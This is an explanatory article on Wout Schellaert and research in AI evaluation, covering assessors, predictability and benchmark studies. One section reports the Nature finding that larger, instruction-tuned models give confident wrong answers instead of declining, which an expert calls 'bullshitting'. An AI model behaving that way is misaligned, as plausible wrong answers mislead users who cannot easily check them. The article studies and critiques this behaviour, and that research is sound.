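# Wout Schellaert: career and research in AI evaluation

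## Who is Wout Schellaert, and where has Schellaert worked?

Wout Schellaert is a computer scientist who works on AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems to learn what they can do, how often they fail and what risks they pose. His latest documented post is at the European AI Office in Brussels, part of the European Commission. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, lists it as his only affiliation. The article appeared in the journal *Science* on 19 February 2026 and concerns how much testing a regulator may demand of AI companies. Before Brussels, he studied at Ghent University in Belgium and did doctoral research at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) in Spain. Much of his published work, nearly all of it co-written, deals with whether anyone can predict which tasks an AI system will get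 wrong.

Much of AI evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Each item, such as a question or prompt, is called an instance. Results are usually published as an aggregate score, a single number that summarizes performance over many instances, most often as an average. Suppose a benchmark has 90 additions and 10 multiplications. System A gets every addition right and every multiplication wrong, while system B makes ten mistakes spread across both kinds of problem with no visible pattern. Both score 90%. Someone using system A can do the multiplications on a calculator and trust the other answers, but someone using system B has to check all 100 answers or accept the errors. The 90% score doesn't show this difference, so researchers need the results for each instance to see it.

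Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can behave like system B. In *PredictaBoard* (2025), Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Schellaert and five co-authors observe that these models often fail unpredictably, even on basic common-sense reasoning, and argue that using a model safely depends on finding a "safe zone" where it is reliable.

### Ghent and Valencia

Schellaert took a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Ghent, according to his biography on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) at the University of Cambridge. He went on to a doctorate in Valencia. On an old personal website, he describes its subject as AI evaluation and testing, and lists artificial life, the programming language Rust and the semantic web among his other technical interests. LCFI describes the doctoral topic more narrowly, as the anticipation of AI capabilities.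 Both profiles still list him as a PhD student, but they are undated and appear to predate his post in Brussels.

In Valencia, Schellaert was based at VRAIN, the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is part of UPV. VRAIN has 114 researchers, according to UPV's *Institut Universitari Valencià d'investigació en Intel·ligència Artificial*. Schellaert has often co-authored papers with José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, both from the Valencia group.

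Hernández-Orallo has focused his long career on measuring natural and artificial intelligence. In his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he argues for a more integrated view of the two. He is now Director of Research at LCFI, on partial leave from his chair in Valencia, which connects him to both the Spanish and British parts of Schellaert's early career. Martínez-Plumed has published with Hernández-Orallo since at least 2018, on subjects including the difficulty of individual test items and the effect of AI on jobs.

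In Martínez-Plumed's *Publications*, the joint papers with Schellaert begin in February 2022 with *Training on the Test Set*, which the three presented at AAAI, a large AI conference. It was a runner-up for the conference's "Blue Sky Idea" award. The list runs to 2025 and includes work on assessors (separate models that estimate, before an AI system runs, whether it will succeed), a 2023 article in *Science* about how researchers report test results, and a 2024 study in *Nature* of reliability in larger language models. Schellaert is first author of some of these papers and one of many co-authors on others. The same Cambridge and Valencia network has also produced research without him, such as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a large study of how to forecast performance on unseen tasks.

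### The Cambridge projects

LCFI names three of its projects on which Schellaert collaborated: Kinds of Intelligence, RECOG-AI and Animal-AI. They overlap heavily.

Kinds of Intelligence is the broadest of them, a research programme that treats AI systems as "another kingdom of species", in the words of LCFI's *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*. Its researchers study what AI systems do, using methods that psychologists developed for humans and other animals, and hope this will make the systems' behaviour easier to explain and predict. LCFI contrasts this with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by analysing its internal computations.

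RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence) applied that outlook to measuring AI systems. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the project from 2021 to 2023. LCFI's *RECOG-AI* describes how the researchers start with a capability from cognitive psychology, such as object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. They translate the capability into a skill (finding a hidden reward), the skill into individual tests, and each test into many instances that differ only in surface features. A system that passes one instance may be relying on an incidental feature, perhaps the colour of a wall. Passing many variants is stronger evidence that it has the capability. The project also included a protocol for reinterpreting existing benchmarks in terms of capabilities and a new benchmark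 set in a three-dimensional world.

That world was the Animal-AI Environment, a video game also used for experiments. It dates from 2019, before the project began. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) presents its third version, and Schellaert is one of the paper's 14 authors.

The set-up imitates a classic animal experiment. A human player or a computer program steers a small agent around a walled arena, trying to collect rewarding objects, which represent food, and avoid punishing ones, which represent things like electric shocks. In timed tasks the score falls slightly with every step, and the experimenter can set a pass mark. Experimenters can build more elaborate tasks with ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and buttons. In one, a reward drops behind a wall and the agent has to remember that it is there. Because children can play the same tasks as programs,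 researchers can compare the two directly.

Voudouris and colleagues tested the new version with several agents. Two of them, PPO and Dreamer-v3, learned from rewards by trial and error. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, and Dreamer-v3 is a newer one that also learns a model of its surroundings. A third agent followed hand-written rules, and a fourth acted at random as a baseline. On a simple foraging task, the first three comfortably beat the random agent.

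A second task copied the operant chamber, a box in which an animal presses a lever for food. The agent had to find a button, press it from the correct side and then fetch the reward. The experimenters trained each learner in two ways, either on the finished task alone or through five stages, the first of which placed the agent directly in front of the button. PPO never learned to press the button without the stages, and with them it solved some cases but still did not do significantly better than chance. Dreamer-v3 beat chance with both kinds of training and did better with the stages.

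The third test was much larger, with 900 tasks on ten levels, from fetching food in an open arena to causal reasoning. An earlier competition had used the same tasks, so the researchers could work out where their agents would have finished among 64 places. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th, the rule-follower 27th, and PPO 61st, one place below the agent that acted at random. These are poor results for Dreamer-v3 and PPO, which had practised on one variant of every task, while the developers of the competition's two best entries had not seen the tasks at all. However, the winning entry trained for much longer (70 million steps against 25 million), and Voudouris and colleagues think that more training and a better curriculum could raise the scores.

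The breakdown by level is more informative than the ranking. Dreamer-v3 was above chance on four of the ten levels, which an overall pass rate would not have shown. The two best competition entries did better than 59 children aged six to ten at fetching food and roughly matched them on tasks about choosing between rewards. All the agents and the children had trouble with causal reasoning, memory for hidden objects and judgements of number.

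Schellaert's contribution to this was mainly technical. Voudouris and colleagues credit him with software, validation, investigation, data curation and editing, but do not list him among those who conceived the work. One of the accompanying tools automatically generates variations of a task, such as versions in different colours, so that experimenters can check whether a change that should be irrelevant worsens an agent's performance. Its code is hosted under the GitHub account "wschella", which is consistent with his software credit. Schellaert also co-wrote two related papers in 2024, one on object permanence in learning agents and one that introduced a battery of more than 5,000 tasks about how objects can be moved and used.

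### Advisory work and a statement on safety

During the doctorate, Schellaert also advised companies and policy-making bodies on AI evaluation, according to LCFI and *Wout Schellaert*, a short profile on the events website of the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. Neither source names a client, so it is hard to judge how much the advice mattered.

Schellaert's colleagues had already worked with the OECD on its AI and the Future of Skills project, which measures what AI and robots can do and compares this with human skills. The project has since led to a set of OECD indicators, published in beta, that cover nine domains from language to the manipulation of objects. In the first volume of the project's report series, Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* proposed a taxonomy of 14 abilities for describing AI systems. Martínez-Plumed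 contributed to a chapter on assessing AI with education tests in the second volume, published in 2023. It is unclear whether Schellaert also contributed to that chapter, because Martínez-Plumed's publication list names only three of its many authors.

Schellaert explains why he does this work in *Wout Schellaert*, a short, undated statement to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He writes that AI will radically transform the world, for better or worse, and that he is worried by "the apparent lack of societal control over the development and direction of AI". He says that being close to the technology gives him a sense of responsibility, and that he wants to help build controls and safeguards so that the outcome is not left to chance.

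The second half of the statement connects this worry to his research. Schellaert argues that a machine is safe to deploy only if there is reason to expect it to perform well in the situations it will face. In his view, anyone without good grounds for ruling out a catastrophic failure should expect one. Whoever wants to use the system therefore needs evidence of how it will behave. An average benchmark score does not provide that evidence for a particular situation, so he studies how to predict performance on new problems and on individual instances of them.

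### The European AI Office

Schellaert moved to Brussels around 2025. *PredictaBoard*, from February of that year, lists VRAIN as Schellaert's only affiliation, and a year later, in *Science*, the only affiliation is the AI Office. These dates give only an approximate window, since affiliations on papers can lag behind job changes. The public profiles and papers don't include a job title, a start date, a thesis title, supervisors, a defence or any post later than February 2026.

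The AI Office, which Schellaert joined after studying how to test AI in Valencia, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models able to perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists, in six units, one of which deals with AI safety. The office can require AI companies to test their models. Under the Act, the Commission may also evaluate the models itself, request information from the companies that provide them, and impose sanctions.

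Schellaert's former colleagues already had ties to the Commission. Between 2020 and 2022, Martínez-Plumed co-wrote several reports for AI Watch, the Commission's project for monitoring AI, often with Emilia Gómez of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Hernández-Orallo sits on the AI Office's scientific panel. Gómez and Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote the 2026 *Science* article, which has 22 authors, so the collaboration with Valencia and Cambridge continued after Schellaert changed employers.

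The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) lists Schellaert as one of nine AI Office staff members who co-wrote the article. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the Commission says the article does not represent the AI Office's views or commit the office to anything.

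## How can an AI system's failures be predicted before it runs?

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed using ordinary machine learning to predict an AI system's failures on individual instances. Their tool, the assessor, learns from past test results to estimate how likely a system is to succeed on a new instance. They write it as

R̂(r | π, μ)

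Here r is a result, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system's profile, π, might include its size and architecture, and μ describes the instance. The vertical bar means "given" and the hat marks an estimate, so the expression is the estimated probability of result r when system π runs on instance μ. Each training record contains a system, an instance and the result, so testing 20 models on 10,000 questions yields 200,000 records.

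The paper's title plays on the machine learning rule that researchers must not train a system on its own test set, because it could then score well by memorising answers. In the paper, only the assessor learns from the test, and the tested system does not change.

An aggregate score averages r over all instances and discards μ. In the earlier example of 90 additions and 10 multiplications, an assessor trained on system A's results could learn to give every new multiplication a probability of success near zero. For system B, whose mistakes follow no visible pattern, an assessor could do little better than predict 90% each time. Averaging an assessor's predictions gives an overall score, but you can't work out from that average which instances failed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that every deployed AI system come with its own assessor.

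### A trial on GPT-3

The first trial on language models came the same year in *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022), which lists Schellaert as one of five authors. The paper tested whether a small assessor could predict when a far larger model would fail. The aim was to save the money and energy wasted when a large model runs and gives a wrong answer.

They chose data wrangling, which means converting messy data, such as dates typed in different ways, into one format. Each prompt gave the model up to ten worked examples and one new item to convert, and only an exact match counted as correct. The records covered four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 Google models, about 232,000 results in all. The researchers trained the assessor on 194,000 of them and tested it on the other 38,000. They kept all models' results for the same item on the same side of the split,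 so that the assessor couldn't learn an item's difficulty from one model's result and use it to predict another's.

The assessor was a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of decision trees, in this case 100. Its inputs were 54 yes-or-no features of each text, such as whether it contains digits or starts with a lower-case letter, along with facts about the model. Each prediction took roughly 1,450 simple comparisons, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a model with billions of parameters.

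Zhou and colleagues judged the assessor by two common measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the actual result. Zero is perfect, and answering "50%" every time gives 0.25. On the GPT-3 results, the assessor reached an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.135. GPT-3's own confidence in its answers did slightly better, at 0.929 and 0.110, but it is only available after the model has run.

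Some of the assessor's predictive power came from the fact that bigger models succeed more often. Its AUROC fell to about 0.87 when its input left out both the model's identity and size.

The researchers then tested a rule that withheld any prompt to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. On about 24,600 GPT-3 test prompts, the rule withheld 5,340, or 21.7%. GPT-3 would have failed on 5,114 of these, which made up 46% of all its failures in the set, and answered the other 226 correctly.

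This is a good result for saving money, since it cuts more than a fifth of the computing and loses under 2% of the correct answers, but it is much weaker as a safety measure. The share of correct answers among the prompts that went through rose from 55.2% to 69.2%, so nearly a third were still wrong. The assessor also gave each prompt it rejected less than a 1% chance of success, but 4.2% of them would have succeeded. Zhou and colleagues note that much of the assessor's disadvantage against GPT-3's own confidence came from this kind of miscalibration, which standard corrections might reduce.

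It remained unclear whether assessors would work on anything other than data wrangling. Schellaert addressed this as first author of *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, a 26-page journal article written with Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo. *Publications* dates the article to 2025, and *PredictaBoard* appears to summarise the same study under the year 2024. According to that summary, the assessors were effective across different model sizes and on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. They also beat the models' own confidence, which the 2022 assessor had not managed. The summary gives no figures for the size of the advantage, and it is not independent, because all three researchers also co-wrote *PredictaBoard*.

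### Should predictability come before performance?

These experiments are part of a broader programme that Zhou, Casares and colleagues set out as a research field in *Predictable artificial intelligence*. The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2023, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in January 2026. Schellaert is one of its 15 authors and is credited with helping to conceive and draft it.

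"Predictable Artificial Intelligence" defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators" of AI systems in use, which are measurable outcomes such as whether an answer is correct or a journey is safe. The definition doesn't include the system's detailed behaviour. Passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether it will get them there safely, but they don't need to foresee every turn. Similarly, people often use generative AI to get something they could not have predicted, but they can still ask beforehand whether the result is likely to be good.

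The definition covers long-range forecasts as well as predictions about single prompts. The best-known tools for such forecasts are scaling laws, formulas that estimate a language model's average error from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A developer can apply them to a model that does not exist yet, but they usually describe performance on a whole dataset rather than on a single prompt. Schellaert wrote about scaling laws in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, a March 2024 workshop paper with Ronan Hamon, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo.

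For the mathematical version, the authors measure the opposite quality, unpredictability:

Q(p, E, F) = min over p̂ in F of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

An instance i, a system s and a user u come from a range of situations E. The outcome v occurs according to the true probabilities p. A predictor p̂ estimates the outcome in advance, and S is the penalty for a poor estimate, such as the squared error used in the Brier score. 𝔼 is the average over all the situations. F is the family of predictors available under a limit on data, computing power or complexity. Q is the average penalty of the best predictor in that family.

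Whether a system is predictable therefore depends on the available predictors. The paper describes six imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One has trouble only on winding roads, so a simple formula with one input predicts its failures well. For another, the formula needs two inputs, bends and fog. Two more fail in patterns that no simple formula of this kind captures, though a more complex one might. Pure chance sets a minimum error for any predictor. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best possible estimate is 70%, and its Brier score is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

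In data from an Animal-AI competition, predicting each agent's success from its own average gave a Brier score of 0.176. Adding a few facts about the instance (the reward's size, distance and position along one axis) improved the score modestly, to 0.154.

The paper argues that predictability "should be prioritised over performance" because trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on it. If people can foresee a failure, they can avoid the task or give it to someone else, and a court can ask whether they should have done so. High average performance is little help to someone who encounters a failure that nobody could foresee.

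A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and *Reject Before You Run* reports a case close to this. The smallest of the Google models got under 2% of its items right, and the assessor's Brier score for it was 0.005, the best for any of the 26 models.

The preprint version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that its formula gives zero unpredictability to a system that is always wrong, just as it does to one that is always right. It therefore recommends looking for the best available compromises between predictability and performance. It also defines a "validity envelope", the largest set of situations in which average performance stays above one limit and prediction error stays below another. A system that always fails has no validity envelope for any performance limit above zero.

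This answer is sensible, but it gives up the claim that predictability comes first. If that claim were true, the useless system would be better than one that is right 95% of the time and makes its few mistakes at random. With the envelope, both qualities are required and neither has priority. The paper's weaker claim still holds, that the more predictable system is preferable when all else is equal.

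The objection also applies to less extreme cases. In one illustration, Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe a program that sends complaints to one of five departments at random and is therefore right 20% of the time. They define predictability as the best predictor's chance of correctly foretelling whether the program will be right, and they put this program's predictability at 20% too. But a predictor that always answered "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time, so by their definition a program can score well on predictability just by being wrong most of the time.

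In the Animal-AI competition, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the authors suggest that Juohmaru could be the better choice. Which is better depends on how much harm an unexpected failure does compared with leaving a task undone, and that differs from one use to another.

### Scoring a model together with its assessor

People are poor at predicting AI failures themselves, which makes assessors more necessary. In one online challenge, participants did only slightly better than chance at predicting when GPT-4 would answer correctly. *Predictable artificial intelligence* describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people's forecasts of an AI's success had an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better than answering "50%" every time. Participants tended to distrust the AI after it failed one question they found easy, and to trust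 it too much after it answered one hard question correctly.

*PredictaBoard*, a 2025 benchmark, scores a model and its assessor as a pair to encourage better assessors and more predictable models. The assessor first estimates the model's chance of success on each prompt. The evaluator then picks a threshold, rejects the prompts below it and counts the model's errors on the rest. Raising the threshold normally removes more errors but also leaves fewer prompts. The pair is scored at the lowest threshold that keeps errors within a chosen tolerance, such as 5%, and it does better the fewer prompts it rejects there. In real use, rejected prompts could go to a person or a more reliable system.

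Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly. An assessor accepts 60 of the prompts, and the model gets 57 of those right. Rejecting the other 40% lowers the error rate from 20% to 5%. This prevents 17 of the 20 errors, but the user also loses 23 correct answers. A perfect assessor could meet the same 5% limit by rejecting only 16 prompts, all of which the model would get wrong.

Now suppose the assessor picks its 60 prompts at random. On average, 48 of the answers will be right and 12 wrong, so the user loses 32 correct answers and the error rate is still 20%. Picking fewer prompts at random doesn't help either. An assessor can lower the error rate only if its estimates carry some information about success.

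Scoring a system and its assessor as a pair also deals with systems that always fail. The assessor can be flawless, but the pair has to reject every answer because none is correct.

*PredictaBoard* bars assessors from using the model's answer. This avoids running the model on prompts it would probably fail, and it keeps a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor. Assessors may still use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

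As a baseline, the team paired each of 41 language models with each of 12 simple assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. Each assessor converted prompts into numbers using one of four standard methods, then applied one of three common classifiers. The team trained the assessors on results from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with about 11,400 questions in the dataset. It then tested them on unseen MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of about 5,800 problems not used in training. The team released the result for every instance, a practice Schellaert and others had called for in 2023.

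Most of the assessors performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of around 0.7. The table gives the lowest rejection rate any pair achieved at each tolerance.

| Error tolerance | Familiar test (MMLU-Pro) | Unfamiliar test (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.2% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 94.9% | 100% |

The 15.2% figure is less impressive given that the best model already answered 75% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so the assessor only had to raise that to 80%. At a tolerance of 5%, the best pair rejected 19 out of 20 prompts, and no pair could meet that limit on the unfamiliar test. The two columns are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o, the strongest model on MMLU-Pro, has no results on BIG-Bench Hard, and the tests differ in difficulty. Still, the assessors that did best on familiar questions did not do best on unfamiliar ones. The assessors were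 deliberately basic, and their results are a baseline for others to improve on.

### Newer results without Schellaert

Predictions seem to improve a good deal when the instances are better described. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated test questions on 18 scales according to how much they demand of abilities such as comprehension, knowledge and quantitative reasoning. The assessor, again a random forest, learned from these ratings. They tested it on 15 language models and questions from 20 benchmarks.

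The assessor's average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.81 on tasks missing from its training data. A language model fine-tuned for the same job matched it on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. An assessor using a standard numerical encoding of the text, more like those in *PredictaBoard*, scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar ones. Estimates based on the ratings were also well calibrated, with predicted and actual success rates differing by only about two percentage points on average, even on unfamiliar tasks.

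The assessor's AUROC of 0.81 is much better than the 0.7 or so in *PredictaBoard*. Part of the gap may exist because questions from 20 benchmarks probably vary more in difficulty than questions from one, which makes successes easier to tell from failures. Given one success and one failure, the assessor still ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five. That is accurate enough to help decide which model should get a question, but not nearly accurate enough to rule out a rare and dangerous error. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

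Forecasting the score on a whole benchmark without any test results is harder. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), another team gave GPT-5 only a written description of a benchmark and how the test would run, and asked it to predict the score from 0 to 100. On a set of 2025 benchmarks, selected to limit the risk that results had leaked to the model, its forecasts were off by 14.6 points on average. Such a forecast can help a researcher judge whether a planned benchmark will be far too easy or too hard, but it doesn't identify which questions a model will get wrong.

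For AI agents that work on long software and cybersecurity tasks, the time a human expert would need helps predict whether the agent will succeed. In experiments with a task collection called HCAST, an agent's chance of success fell along a smooth curve as that time increased. A user can tell from the curve that a four-hour task is riskier than a ten-minute one, but an assessor needs to know more about the tasks themselves to tell which of two four-hour tasks will fail.

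## Did larger language models become less reliable?

Most people who use a chatbot have no assessor to warn them of a likely failure, so they judge by how hard a question looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested how well this works and published the results in *Nature* on 25 September 2024 as *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They found that newer language models gave more correct answers than older ones but were less reliable.

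The two findings are compatible because "reliable" in the paper means that a model's errors follow a pattern that users can understand and work around. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators and the failures did little harm. Later models can add numbers of 50 digits or more, which encourages people to trust them with arithmetic, even though one of them gets 3913 + 92 wrong.

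Schellaert is the second of six authors, all from the Valencia group or linked to it. The study's code is hosted under Schellaert's GitHub account, according to Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, a catalogue page that reproduces the code's documentation. The code covers querying the models, grading their answers and surveying human participants. The documentation describes it as a long effort by several authors and does not list their individual contributions.

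### Design of the study

Developers had improved language models mainly by scaling them up and shaping them up. Scaling up means making a model larger or training it on more data with more computing power. Shaping up means adjusting a trained model with instructions, human feedback or output filters. A "raw" model, one without any shaping, continues a text but has no training in following requests.

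The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by a large scientific collaboration. The GPT-3 models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The most advanced models tested were the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Nine of the shaped-up LLaMA and BLOOM models had a raw version of the same size, so the researchers could separate the effects of shaping from those of scaling.

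All 32 models answered questions from five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
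| Transforms | Rework a given text, for example by shortening the talks in an agenda | 730 | Length of the texts and amount of editing |

The researchers asked every question in 15 phrasings, taken from or modelled on sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so a program sorted them by fixed rules into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response declines to answer, makes an excuse or isn't an answer.

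The researchers used a common scale to compare difficulty across such different tasks. In the first of two human studies, they asked online participants how hard they found various questions and had them attempt some. For most benchmarks, they then chose the measure of difficulty that best matched the participants' expectations and used an S-shaped curve to convert it into a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how likely people think an average person is to fail. For example, the sum 24427 + 7120, which needs a single carry, scores 35.25, and the seven-letter anagram "ngiotuq" ("quoting") scores 50.42.

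The paper also gives scores for a three-letter anagram (18.42) and a 16-letter one (96.78). All three anagrams fit the following curve closely, where n is the number of letters:

difficulty = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.376 × (n − 6.96)))

On this curve, each extra letter multiplies the expected odds of failure by about 1.46. This figure is somewhat less precise than it looks, because the scores are based on the expectations of mostly non-expert participants, and the authors advise against reading much into small differences.

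### Errors on easy questions

Models generally got fewer answers right on questions that people considered harder, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition.

But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could trust the models to be correct. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions of easy to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

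Zhou and colleagues summarise this with difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model's errors fall on the tasks that people find hard. A model has perfect concordance if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Concordance is stricter than correlation. If a model's success rate falls gradually from 90% on the easiest questions to 40% on the hardest, success correlates strongly with difficulty, but there is no point at which a user should switch from trusting the model to distrusting it. For correct answers, the shaped-up models had lower concordance than the raw ones.

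Concordance can drop without a model getting worse at anything. Suppose a model answers 80% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, and its successor answers 80% and 50%. The successor is at least as good on both, but difficulty is now a weaker predictor of where it will fail. Someone who asks only easy questions is no worse off. Schellaert and his co-authors worry that people will see the model succeed on hard questions and stop checking its answers to easy ones. That is plausible, but their human studies measured how people judge questions and answers, not how trust in a model grows with use.

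### More answers, right and wrong

The evidence on avoidance is more troubling. Avoidance fell drastically from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned version of the largest, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction but less sharply.

Correct and incorrect answers can increase together. In an invented example of 100 questions, a raw model gets 10 right, avoids 60 and gets 30 wrong, while its shaped-up successor gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The successor is five times as accurate, but it also gives 15 more wrong answers. The paper tracks this with the ratio i / (a + i), where i is the number of incorrect answers and a the number of avoidant ones. It calls this ratio "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions on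 matters one knows nothing about. In the example, the ratio rises from 33% to 90%. But the share of attempted answers that are wrong falls from 75% to 47%, so whether the successor is more trustworthy depends on which measure matters to the user.

Both kinds of improvement contributed to the trend. Shaped-up models avoided answering far less often than raw ones and gave far more wrong answers. Among the raw models, those trained with more computing power also gave considerably more wrong answers. As questions became harder, errors became more frequent, but avoidance rarely increased as much.

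Much of the older models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which the study counts in the same category as "I don't know", so their higher avoidance rate doesn't show that they were more modest. When shaped-up models did avoid a question, they more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason. The study describes this change as welcome, but inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Although the drop was mostly in obvious failures, it still matters to users, because a plausible wrong answer is more likely to mislead them than gibberish is.

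Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by pursuing high benchmark scores and models that look diligent. Human feedback had usually penalised hedged answers, and larger training sets tended to include more difficult material. The study didn't test these explanations, but if they are right, the trend resulted from developers' choices and could be reversed.

### Sensitivity to wording

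Prompting stability is the chance that an answer stays in the same category, such as correct, when the user words the question differently. The newer, shaped-up models were much more stable than the raw ones, especially in the GPT family. The largest raw GPT-3 model and the LLaMA models were highly sensitive to wording, even for something as unambiguous as addition, and some of the raw models' abilities showed only with carefully chosen prompts.

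Stability is only useful if the answers are good, since a model that gets a question wrong in all 15 phrasings is perfectly stable. Pockets of sensitivity to phrasing also remained at various levels of difficulty. Some phrasings produced fewer errors than usual on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who chooses a prompt because it worked on a hard problem may get worse results on simple ones.

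### Can people catch the errors?

In the second human study, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct, which participants typically did with 10% to 40% of wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all*. SiliconANGLE's *Even as larger AI models improve, answering more questions leads to more* (2024) instead gives 10% as the rate for easy questions and 40% as the rate for hard ones. Engadget's range fits the paper better, because the paper found few areas where people's mistakes were rare, even among easy questions. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to them.

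In a 2024 press release from the Universitat Politècnica de València, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution", because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results. He called for "a fundamental change" in how developers design general-purpose AI, especially for high-risk uses.

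The data support the narrower claim that lay people without help miss too many errors. The participants were mostly non-experts, paid £9 an hour, so the study doesn't show how many errors a chemist would miss when checking an answer about chemistry. The anagram results suggest that supervision can work when an answer is easy to verify. If participants accepted at most 40% of the wrong answers on other tasks, their supervision is still far too weak a safeguard for a prescription, but it may be tolerable for a list of restaurant ideas.

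Later research suggests that supervision can be improved. A study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers also found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the models' explanations conveyed how uncertain the models were (UC Irvine, 2025). This counts against Schellaert's dismissal of supervision but supports the call for a change in design, because the model's output has to change.

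"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" suggests that developers could train models on data about which questions people find hard and which errors they overlook. They could also teach models when to decline to answer, or pair them with a separate AI supervisor, similar to the assessor. The study did not build or test any of these remedies, so it supports the need for change but does not show which would work.

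### Reception

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four outside experts. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the article rigorous and its approach novel. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, at the same university, thought it was very well done, and Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid said it confirmed an existing suspicion. The philosopher Mike Hicks of the University of Glasgow, quoted by SiliconANGLE, called the models' behaviour "bullshitting", meaning that they were getting better at pretending to be knowledgeable.

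The main objection was the age of the models. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out that the journal had received the article in June 2023 and took more than a year to publish it. Haya thought the findings probably extended to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were built much like earlier models. But OpenAI's o1, released two weeks before the article, was trained to work through a chain of reasoning before answering. When Haya tried the paper's example prompts on a preview of o1, it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

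Kaltenbrunner also objected that anagrams, long additions and geographical puzzles are particularly hard for language models, and that few people use the models for such tasks. The objection is fair for those three of the five benchmarks, but it applies less to the transforms benchmark, which includes practical jobs such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. GPT and LLaMA models failed on easy items there too.

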